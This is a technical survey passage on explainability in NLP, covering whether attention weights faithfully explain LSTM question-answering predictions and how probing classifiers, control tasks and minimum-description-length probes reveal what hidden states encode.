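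These models build each sentence's vector from only that sentence, the question and a candidate answer. A weight on a sentence is therefore a weight on what that sentence contains, which makes the attention weights easier to interpret. In an LSTM that reads a whole passage, each word's vector also contains information about other words.

Even when a sentence-level attention map highlights the right sentence, it doesn't show how the model uses that sentence. Blohm and colleagues added ten words to the end of a plot. They drew the words from common words, the question and the wrong answers, and adjusted them to lower the model's confidence. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 81.11% to 23.22%, although the added words formed no meaningful sentence. The models seem to answer largely by matching words.

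### Comparing the weights with attribution scores

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) named two properties that attention weights should have if they explain predictions faithfully. The weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. Jain and Wallace tested for both properties on several tasks, including the CNN questions and the first three bAbI tasks.

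Their main model reads the passage with a bidirectional LSTM, uses the question to compute the attention weights, and passes only the weighted sum to the final layer. It answered 64% of the CNN questions correctly, and 100%, 48% and 62% on the three bAbI tasks. For comparison, they trained an averaging encoder, which passes each word's vector through one further layer without using information from neighbouring words.

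Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each passage by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of words and subtracts the share of pairs in opposite order from the share in the same order. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, a value of 0.20 means that two rankings agree on 60% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. The table gives the average correlation between attention and each measure:

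| Questions | LSTM: gradients | LSTM: leave-one-out | Averaging encoder: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one sentence needed | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two sentences needed | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three sentences needed | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The correlation on CNN was statistically significant for 99% of the questions, but the articles are so long that even a weak correlation reaches significance.

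The equations explain much of the difference between the encoders. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when they computed gradients, so a word could affect the answer only through the hidden states in the weighted sum $r$. If $F$ is the score of the answer, the gradient for word $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = \sum_{s} \alpha_s \left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial F}{\partial r}$$

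In the averaging encoder, $x_t$ affects only $h_t$, so the sum has a single term. That term is proportional to $\alpha_t$, so some agreement between attention and gradients is built in. In a bidirectional LSTM, $x_t$ can affect every hidden state. In the example about Sandra and Daniel, the first "Sandra" might have an attention weight of only 0.03 but a large gradient, because it also influences the answer through the hidden state at "garden".

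Jain and Wallace suspected the same cause, that the weights belong to hidden states but are displayed over single words in the heat map. Switching to the averaging encoder alone doesn't solve the problem, because that encoder was markedly less accurate at question answering.

A low correlation doesn't prove that attention is at fault. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, and that how high the correlation should be is subjective. Kendall's $\tau$ also counts every pair of words equally, and in a long article most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter, so their order is close to random. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet leave-one-out agrees with gradients better than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace do allow that attention might still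 agree well with the other measures on the few most important words.

Mohankumar and colleagues think $\tau$ is misleading for this reason and use Pearson's correlation instead, which depends more on the large values. For their LSTM, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.58 on CNN but only 0.16 on the bAbI questions that need two sentences. Their LSTM reads in only one direction, so the comparison with Jain and Wallace isn't exact, but the poor agreement that Jain and Wallace found on CNN is probably partly due to the choice of statistic. Agreement on the two-sentence questions is poor with both statistics.

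### Changing the weights and keeping the hidden states

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but not the hidden states. They first shuffled each passage's weights among its words 100 times. For each shuffle, they measured the total variation distance between the original and new outputs. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. If the probability of "garden" drops from 0.95 to 0.90 and other answers gain that 0.05, the distance is 0.05.

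Shuffling the attention weights hardly changed many predictions, even when one word had started with most of the weight. The median change was 0.006. A highly weighted word may therefore not be the reason for a prediction, even when it looks like a perfect explanation, as "waste" did in a film review that the model rated negative.

They then searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the original ones that leave the output nearly the same. For question answering, they allowed the output to change by a total variation distance of at most 0.05. They measured how much the weights differed by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most about 0.69, when no word has weight in both. Many of the alternatives they found were close to that maximum. For the film review, they found weights that gave the same prediction but emphasised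 "was" instead of "waste", so someone comparing heat maps of the two sets would infer different reasons for the prediction.

The main exception was identifying diabetes from hospital records. When the model predicted that a patient was diabetic, shifting the attention weights did change its output. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that are almost conclusive evidence of diabetes, so the output changes when those words receive less weight.

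One of their examples of adversarial attention is a bAbI passage much like the running example: "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden." For the question "Where is Sandra?", the adversarial weights changed the output by only 0.003. This is weak evidence against attention because both people are again in the same place. An example from CNN, about a minister who noticed a camera in a shop, doesn't have this flaw, and its output changed by 0.005.

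In question answering too, the question can affect the answer only through the attention weights. Jain and Wallace's model gets practically every question in the first bAbI task right, so its weights must matter in passages such as "Sandra went to the garden. Daniel went to the kitchen," where the answer depends on the question.

Attention weights don't have to fall on any particular word. The hidden states at "kitchen" and at the full stop after it may both record where Daniel is, so weight on either would give the same answer. The weights can therefore be essential to the answer even though the highlighted word is nearly arbitrary.

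Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reproduced and modified these experiments using code that Jain and Wallace had released. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they argued that adversarial weights don't perform as reliably as the learned ones, and that Jain and Wallace therefore hadn't proved that attention is useless for explanation. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that one prediction may have several good explanations, though they would want a model to highlight all of them.

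The reply is persuasive because a trained network computes its attention weights from the hidden states and the question, so weights it would never compute don't explain what it did. But the reply only removes an argument against treating attention as an explanation. Someone who presents a heat map as a faithful explanation still has to show that the highlighted positions affected the answer.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this for networks that classify IMDB film reviews and texts from Yahoo. They set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. If the first "garden" in the running example has a weight of 0.65 and the other eleven tokens have about 0.03 each, setting the weight of "garden" to zero raises each of the others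 to about 0.09. Unlike leave-one-out, this procedure keeps the word in the input, so the word still influences other hidden states.

If attention is informative, removing the highest weight should often change the decision when removing a random one does not, and the reverse should almost never happen. Serrano and Smith call the overall results of these single-weight tests "tentatively positive". In many cases neither removal changed the decision, and these cases provide little evidence about which state mattered. The test is also lenient. A state with a weight of 0.65 makes up most of the weighted sum, so it would be strange if removing it usually had less effect than removing one with a weight of 0.03.

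*Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a Python library that draws attention as a heatmap or as lines between words. Users can edit the input or the weights by hand and immediately see how the prediction changes. Reading comprehension passages are too long for an ordinary heatmap, so the tool first shows each sentence as a coloured bar, and users open the ones that interest them.

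In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model wrongly predicted that "A woman is drinking green tea" follows from "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea". The attention linked the two occurrences of "green". When the researchers removed that link, the model's prediction became correct, so the link had contributed to the error.

Attention was a less reliable explanation in their reading-comprehension example. The BiDAF model answered a "how many" question, and its attention linked "many" with "Two" in the sentence that held the answer. But when they replaced "how many" with "which", BiDAF still gave the correct answer, so it evidently didn't need the word "many". Five doctoral students tried the tool for half an hour each, and most said it helped them identify possible problems with a model.

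### Why different weights can give the same answer

Mohankumar and colleagues looked for the reason why shuffling often has so little effect, and they found it in the hidden states. Suppose that $\bar{h}$ is the average of a passage's $n$ hidden states, and that $d_t$ is the difference between $h_t$ and this average. Because the attention weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is

$$r = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \bar{h} + \sum_t \alpha_t d_t$$

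The average does not depend on the weights. If the differences $d_t$ are small, all possible weights give nearly the same $r$ and usually the same answer.

To measure how similar the hidden states are, they use conicity, the average cosine similarity between each state and the average state:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \cos(h_t, \bar{h})$$

The conicity of a set of hidden states is 1 if they all point in the same direction. If $n$ states have the same length and are at right angles to one another, it is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.04 for an article of 760 words. Mohankumar and colleagues got the same value for random directions on the CNN articles. The hidden states of their trained LSTM had a conicity of 0.45 on those articles, and between 0.43 and 0.77 across all their datasets.

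They describe such states as lying in a narrow cone, which is an exaggeration for question answering. A cosine of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees from the average, which leaves a lot of room for states to differ. The four question-answering datasets have conicities between 0.43 and 0.56, while two of the text classification datasets reach 0.77. If high conicity makes attention weights interchangeable, they should be less interchangeable in question answering.

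High conicity doesn't guarantee that the attention weights are irrelevant. The hidden states $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.9, -0.1)$ have a conicity of 0.99. If the final matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 0 and the second by 50, the first state gives a score of 5 and the second a score of −5, so the answer depends entirely on the attention weights. The effect of small differences between states depends on the final layer, so conicity has to be combined with a direct test, such as shuffling the attention weights.

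#### Forcing the hidden states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues changed the LSTM in two ways to make its hidden states less similar. Their Orthogonal LSTM computes each new hidden state as usual, then subtracts its component along the sum of the earlier states. If the earlier states add up to $(1, 0)$ and the LSTM computes $(0.6, 0.5)$, the new hidden state becomes $(0, 0.5)$. The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary equations but adds a conicity penalty to the training loss, so it is trained for both accurate predictions and dissimilar states.

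The results for question answering, with accuracy in percent followed by conicity, were:

| Questions | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one sentence needed | 99.1; 0.56 | 100.0; 0.07 | 99.9; 0.22 |
| bAbI, two sentences needed | 40.1; 0.48 | 40.2; 0.05 | 56.1; 0.21 |
| bAbI, three sentences needed | 47.7; 0.43 | 50.9; 0.10 | 51.2; 0.12 |
| CNN | 63.1; 0.45 | 58.2; 0.06 | 54.3; 0.07 |

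Both changes reduce conicity sharply. Neither lowers accuracy on bAbI, and the Orthogonal LSTM does much better than the ordinary LSTM on questions that need two sentences. But on CNN, accuracy falls by about 5 points with the Diversity LSTM and 9 with the Orthogonal LSTM. Mohankumar and colleagues describe performance as mostly comparable, which understates the drop on CNN, the only dataset here with real news articles. The content shared by the hidden states may have helped the model keep track of a long article.

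Shuffling the weights changed the output of both new models considerably, while for several datasets the ordinary LSTM's output hardly changed. The weights of the Diversity LSTM also agreed much better with attribution scores. The table shows average Pearson correlations:

| Questions | Gradients: ordinary | Gradients: Diversity | Integrated gradients: ordinary | Integrated gradients: Diversity |
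|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one sentence needed | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| bAbI, two sentences needed | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| bAbI, three sentences needed | 0.39 | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| CNN | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

These figures support the idea that similar hidden states are part of the problem. They also show that one can train an LSTM whose attention weights are easier to interpret, sometimes without losing accuracy. They are less useful for explaining an ordinary LSTM already in use, because the Diversity LSTM is a different model and may reach its answers differently.

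#### What people preferred

Mohankumar and colleagues also asked people to compare the heat maps. For each of 200 questions from the first bAbI task, three computer science graduates saw the passage, the two models' predictions and both maps, and chose the map that better explained the prediction. The majority chose the Diversity LSTM's map in 99.0% of the comparisons. The result was the same when the graduates were asked which map highlighted only important words.

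This is strong evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness, because the graduates saw only the highlighted text. The ordinary LSTM answered nearly all of these questions correctly, so the positions it used must have contained the information it needed, even if the maps looked odd.

On Yelp reviews, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation marks, which made up only 11.0% of the tokens. The Diversity LSTM gave them 3.1%. Mohankumar and colleagues consider attention to punctuation implausible and suggest that it arises because hidden states summarise the whole context instead of representing single words. If they are right, the weights on punctuation may still be faithful.

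### When the weight falls on the answer

In one test, Mohankumar and colleagues removed hidden states in order of attention weight, highest first, until the model changed its decision. For several datasets they had to remove a large fraction of the ordinary LSTM's states, as Serrano and Smith had also observed with their models, so states with low weights were evidently still contributing. The result for question answering was more favourable to attention, because removing the states with the highest weights quickly changed the ordinary LSTM's answer.

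Mohankumar and colleagues found that in these cases the models tended to put their attention weight on the words of the answer itself, which would be "garden" in the running example. Without the states at those words, the model can no longer produce the answer. The diabetes task probably behaves well for a similar reason, since its evidence also sits in a few places, whereas a sentiment classifier can find signs of a negative opinion throughout a review.

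This result is evidence that attention is a faithful explanation, as Mohankumar and colleagues define the term. It is better evidence than agreement with gradients, because intervening in the network changed the answer. It also fits Blohm and colleagues' finding that accuracy collapses without the most highly weighted sentence.

However, a reader who has just seen the model answer "garden" learns little from a heat map that highlights "garden". If the word occurs twice, the map can usefully indicate which occurrence the model used, but it doesn't show how the model linked that occurrence to Sandra. The LSTM may have made that link several words earlier, when it combined "Sandra" with the words that followed, and attention weights describe only what happens after the hidden states are complete.

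Researchers still debate whether attention explains anything, according to Saha, Majumdar and Mitra's survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), whose current version covers papers up to 2025. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It examines why a language model sometimes uses a word after an instruction that begins with "Do not" and names that word. Where most of the failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The weights therefore didn't indicate whether the model would follow the instruction. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal, which doesn't directly show how a model uses the information it receives.

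## Probes trained on hidden states

Attention weights show which hidden states a model draws on when it answers, but not what those states contain. To find out, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a chosen property of the text from the network's hidden states. If the probe predicts the property well on new texts, the states must contain some information about it. Under this approach, explaining a network means finding out what information it keeps and at which words it gains or loses that information.

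### Freezing the model and training a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the procedure with a notation that keeps the two models apart. The original model $f$ maps a text $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, and its training data is $\mathcal{D}_O$. The vectors that layer $l$ of this model produces for the text are $f_l(x)$. The probe $g$ takes these vectors as its input and predicts a property $\hat{z}$:

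$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

Training the probe requires another dataset, $\mathcal{D}_P$, which contains texts labeled with the correct value of the property. The researcher freezes the weights of $f$, runs $f on these texts and saves the hidden states. The researcher then trains the probe on some of the saved states and measures its accuracy on the others.

In the running example, one could ask whether a forward LSTM has registered where Sandra is. The label for each word is 1 if the text up to and including that word gives Sandra's location, and 0 if it doesn't. In "Sandra went to the garden. Daniel went to the garden." the first four tokens get 0 and the other eight get 1. A linear probe predicts the label from the hidden state:

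$$\hat{z}_t = \sigma(w^{\top} h_t + b)$$

Training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$, using many stories of this kind.

The probe could get 90% of the labels right without using any information about Sandra. Always predicting 1 would get 67% on this passage. A rule that looks only at the current word could get 75%, because "went", "to" and "the" each occur once with each label and the other words are unambiguous. A rule that counts words and predicts 1 from the fifth onward would be right every time. If every story in $\mathcal{D}_P$ starts with Sandra going somewhere, the probe may have learned to read the word count from the LSTM's state. The dataset should therefore include stories in which Daniel moves first, and some in which Sandra never appears.

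Researchers commonly compare a probe with simple baselines. Belinkov also describes a comparison with the same kind of probe trained on the hidden states of a randomized version of the network. A probe can predict a good deal even from a random network's states, so only the margin over this baseline can be due to what the network learned. Some researchers also train a dedicated model to predict the property directly from the text and use its performance as an upper bound.

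Position is a problem for probes of current language models too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how early a state is. As a control, it trains new probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. A probe that only detected position would score equally well on the correct and shuffled labels. Probes trained on the correct labels did better in all 50 cases at the layers in the main analysis. Their average advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The same control would work for Sandra if her location is known by the fifth word in some stories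 and not in others.

### Testing two ways of doing arithmetic

Probes can also test a hypothesis about the steps a network takes to reach its output. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) did this for networks that solve arithmetic problems, using probes they call diagnostic classifiers.

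The artificial language has words for the whole numbers from −10 to 10, for plus and minus, and for the two brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, as in "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )", which means 2. The network reads one word at a time and must output the solution at the end.

Hupkes and colleagues considered two ways a network could evaluate an expression with brackets. With the recursive strategy, it works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the result so far and the operator, then combines them with the bracket's result when the bracket closes. With the cumulative strategy, it keeps a running total for the whole expression. Besides this total, it only has to store the operators, which determine whether it adds or subtracts the next number.

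For the expression $(5 - ((2 - 3) + 7))$, the strategies require these values:

| After reading | Recursive: result in the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Last bracket | −1 | −1 |

Both strategies give the correct answer, so the network's output can't reveal which one it uses. The values in the middle can.

The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to an LSTM but has no separate cell state. Its hidden state had only 15 coordinates. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 of these networks on expressions with up to seven numbers and analysed the best one. For each strategy, they calculated the value it required at each word and trained a linear probe to predict that value from the hidden state.

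On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between the predicted and the required values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe predicted whether the cumulative strategy would add or subtract the next number. It was at least 98% accurate for expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% accurate for those with nine.

Comparing strategies is much more informative here than testing a single probe would be. The probe for the recursive strategy still reached 0.52, which a researcher who tested only that strategy might have taken as partial support for it.

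The network doesn't follow the cumulative strategy exactly, though. The probes did badly on expressions whose brackets all open towards the right, such as $(5 - (2 - (3 + 7)))$. These should be easy for the cumulative strategy, because no number follows a closing bracket and the network never needs an earlier operator again. The values read by the probe also changed gradually at every word, whereas a true running total would change only at each number. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy. A third strategy might fit better, but researchers can only use probes to test hypotheses they have already formulated.

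They chose linear probes because a more powerful classifier might compute the running total itself from other information in the state. The network's output layer is linear too, so it could use any information that a linear probe can read. A linear probe can also combine all 15 coordinates to find information that no single neuron carries.

### Probes of question-answering models

There seems to be no published study that trains probes on an LSTM reader such as BiDAF or DrQA. In related work, Wang and colleagues directly tested the geometry of recurrent readers' hidden states (*Emergent Predication Structure*, 2016). The more detailed probing studies of question answering use BERT.

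In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) trained probes on every layer of BERT models that they had fine-tuned on SQuAD, bAbI or HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require information from several parts of a text. One probe was trained to predict whether a sentence was a supporting fact, meaning that it contained information needed for the answer. For the bAbI question "What is Emily afraid of?", the supporting facts are that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of cats.

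The probe for supporting facts did better in later layers for SQuAD and bAbI. For HotpotQA, its accuracy was never high and was only slightly better than on a BERT model with no question-answering training. In the first five layers of the HotpotQA model, the probe always predicted the more common label, which was enough for a decent score.

Another probe predicted the type of a question, such as whether it asks for a person or a place. Training on SQuAD made the type easier to predict from the fifth layer onwards, while training on bAbI made it harder. Van Aken and colleagues suggest that bAbI's sentences are so regular that a model can find the answer without distinguishing question types. Such a change is better evidence of what a task requires than a probe's score on a single trained model, because BERT already contains a lot of information about language before it learns to answer questions.

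Some of this method would carry over to LSTMs, since bAbI's annotations of supporting facts can serve as labels for any model. But BERT processes all the words together in each of its 12 or 24 layers, while an LSTM updates its state one word at a time, so it is more natural to compare an LSTM's states from word to word than from layer to layer.

In some LSTM question-answering models, a probe also cannot predict the supporting facts from the passage states alone. The passage LSTM in Mohankumar and colleagues' model does not receive the question, so its states for a given passage are the same for "Where is Sandra?" and "Where is Daniel?", although the supporting facts differ. The probe would also need the question vector, and would then itself have to match the question to the passage, which the attention layer does in the original model.

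#### Models trained on random answers

In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) checked whether probe scores depend on how well a model answers questions. They trained some BERT models on the correct answers and others on random noun phrases instead. They then ran edge probes, which predict a grammatical property of a word or phrase from only that word or phrase's vectors.

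The table gives F1 scores for question answering and for four probes. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom, and coreference means two expressions refer to the same thing.

| Training data | Question answering | Semantic roles | Coreference | Part of speech | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question answering | – | 81.1 | 81.2 | 96.1 | 93.0 |
| SQuAD, correct answers | 81.9 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
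| SQuAD, random answers | 7.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA, correct answers | 77.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 94.3 | 90.9 |
| HotpotQA, random answers | 12.5 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 92.0 | 86.2 |

The models trained on random answers were useless at answering questions, yet their probe scores were only about 2 to 7 points below those of the original BERT. A high probe score is therefore not evidence that a model answers questions well, or that it uses grammar to answer them.

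Ray Choudhury and colleagues attribute much of this stability to the probes' test data. They wrote a simple program that looks up each test item in the probe's training data and guesses if it isn't there. Without using BERT, the program scored 88.7 for part of speech and 73.3 for named entities. Because the program can solve so many of the items, a large change in the hidden states can produce only a small change in the overall score. In the model with the worst part-of-speech score, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on items that the program could solve and by 12.3 points on the others.

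They found a similar problem with coreference. On Quoref, a set of questions designed to require it, a fully trained model had an F1 of 69.5, compared with 10.2 when they froze BERT and trained only the question-answering layer on top. Yet the coreference probe's scores for the two models were nearly the same, at 83.1 and 81.7. One reason is that 78% of the probe's test items are pairs that don't corefer, so always answering "no" scores well. In the best case, training on question answering improved accuracy on the pairs that do corefer by 13.3 points, but overall accuracy by only 1.9.

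These results show that a probe's score can stay stable despite a real change, though they don't settle whether the models use coreference. Before comparing two LSTM readers, one should therefore check how many labels a probe could get right without their hidden states.

### How much the probe learns by itself

Even with good test data, the probe may compute something that the network doesn't. If a hidden state preserved every word of "Sandra went to the garden", a powerful enough probe could infer from those words that Sandra's location is known. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from states that preserve the whole input.

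They propose measuring this with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it for every occurrence. If "garden" happens to get the tag for a verb, it counts as a verb throughout the control data. A probe can only do well by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task:

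$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, whose layers are bidirectional LSTMs. For the first of these layers, they obtained the following results in percent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
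| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes tag parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang also found that dropout, the most common way of restricting a probe, didn't reliably make it more selective.

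Ranking layers by a probe's selectivity instead of its accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe tags words more accurately from ELMo's first LSTM layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one to check that a probe doesn't simply learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the tag "verb". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe and takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

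*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that assigning random tags in a control task doesn't guarantee that the representation contains no information about them. A word's vector identifies the word, which is enough to look up its tag. The paper's proposed method, which uses prompts instead of an ordinary probe, reached 74.48% on a control task with random tags. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite.

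Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. They are also an awkward fit for the label for Sandra's location. A probe can't fully predict this label by memorizing words, because the two occurrences of "went" have different labels, so the control for position is more useful here.

#### Measuring how hard the property is to read

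Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that also takes into account how much effort the probe needs. Imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives probability $p(z_i \mid h_i)$ to the correct label, the message needs

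$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(z_i \mid h_i)$$

bits. Without a probe, the twelve yes-or-no labels in the running example take 12 bits. With a probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, they take about 1.8.

However, Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message has to account for the probe as well. In the version that is easier to implement, the online code, Alice sends a small block of labels without a probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue in this way. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

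$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that needs only a few examples gives a short code, while one that has to memorize thousands of arbitrary tags gives a long one.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before any LSTM has processed them:

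| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%): part of speech | Accuracy (%): control | Code (kilobits): part of speech | Code (kilobits): control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a word's random tag never depends on context. The code for the real tags is still shorter, because the probe can learn them from fewer examples. At layer 1, the two accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings and found that code length, unlike accuracy, was stable across them.

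Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), but it doesn't fix every probing test. Ray Choudhury and colleagues expect it wouldn't have changed their results, partly because Voita and Titov's own coreference results were similar for a trained and a random encoder.

### Information that is present but unused

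Control tasks and code lengths help establish that information is present in the hidden states, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could correctly predict Daniel's location even when the question is about Sandra and his location has no effect on the answer.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models store information that their task never requires. Their models included bidirectional LSTMs that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless for the task, they kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They did the same with singular subjects and with singular objects. For comparison, they trained models on equal amounts of ordinary data.

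They then probed the sentence vectors for the property that had never varied. Guessing would get 50%. For the LSTM that uses its last hidden state as the sentence vector, accuracy in percent was:

| Property | Trained on ordinary data | Trained on data where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| Subject number | 81.5 | 78.9 |
| Object number | 72.7 | 72.8 |

A model trained only on past-tense sentences can't have learned to use tense to distinguish answers. The probe still predicts tense almost as well from the model's vectors. It can't be doing so by memorizing words, because the words that marked tense in its test data did not appear in its training data.

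Much of the information apparently comes from the word vectors. Ravichander and colleagues had started their models with GloVe vectors pretrained on large amounts of text. When they trained on the full dataset but started from random word vectors, the tense score for this type of LSTM fell from 74.6% to 63.0%, which is still well above chance. In separate experiments with artificial data, models even encoded properties that varied randomly with respect to the task.

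This matters for question answering because LSTM readers often start from pre-trained word vectors too. If a probe can detect tense in such a reader's hidden states, that information may have come from the word vectors. Ravichander and colleagues' method also suggests training a reader on stories in which everyone always goes to the same place, then checking whether a probe for Sandra's location does any worse on it than on a reader trained on ordinary stories.

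A model can also fail to use information that its task requires. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a bidirectional LSTM that had to restore missing suffixes in Basque. Even where the model predicted the wrong suffix, probes could largely recover the information needed for the right one. These probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information themselves. If the information was already in the hidden states, the model went wrong in how it used it, and a probe alone can't locate that fault.

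Information that is easy for a probe to extract may be more likely to affect a model's predictions. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that properties with shorter codes were more often consistent with what the model predicted. But this is a correlation. To show that the model uses a property, researchers have to change that property in the hidden states and check whether the output changes.

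### Using a probe to change the states

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes on the hidden states of an LSTM language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text. In English, a present-tense verb has to agree with its subject, as in "the dog chases" and "the dogs chase". The model has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural, sometimes across other nouns with a different number. It passes the test if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

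They first trained a linear-style probe for this information on each kind of vector, including the gates, in each of the model's two layers. In the second layer, probes of the cell state were right 91% of the time on sentences where the model chose the correct verb, and 65% where it chose the wrong one. For the hidden state, the figures were 90% and 62%.

Next they trained a separate probe for each word position between the subject and the verb, and tested each one at all the other positions. On sentences the model got right, the probe for the subject's position worked poorly later in the sentence, while probes from the positions in between worked well on one another. The LSTM apparently stores the number in one form at the subject and converts it to another soon after. A low score from one probe therefore doesn't prove the information is gone. To find out whether an LSTM still has Sandra's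 location while it reads about Daniel, one should train a probe on states from that part of the story.

On sentences that the model got wrong, the information was already less readable at the subject and the word after it, before any misleading noun had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened at the subject. They stopped the LSTM there and had the probes predict the number from the hidden and cell states. They then calculated the error $E$ against the correct number and moved each state slightly in the direction that would reduce it:

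$$h' = h - 0.5 \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

The cell state $c$ was changed in the same way, and the LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence without further interference.

For a sentence beginning "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unaltered model slightly preferred "suggest" (−5.70) to the correct "suggests" (−5.75), where a higher score means a more probable word. After the intervention, "suggests" scored −5.69 and "suggest" −6.44. The scores of the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed.

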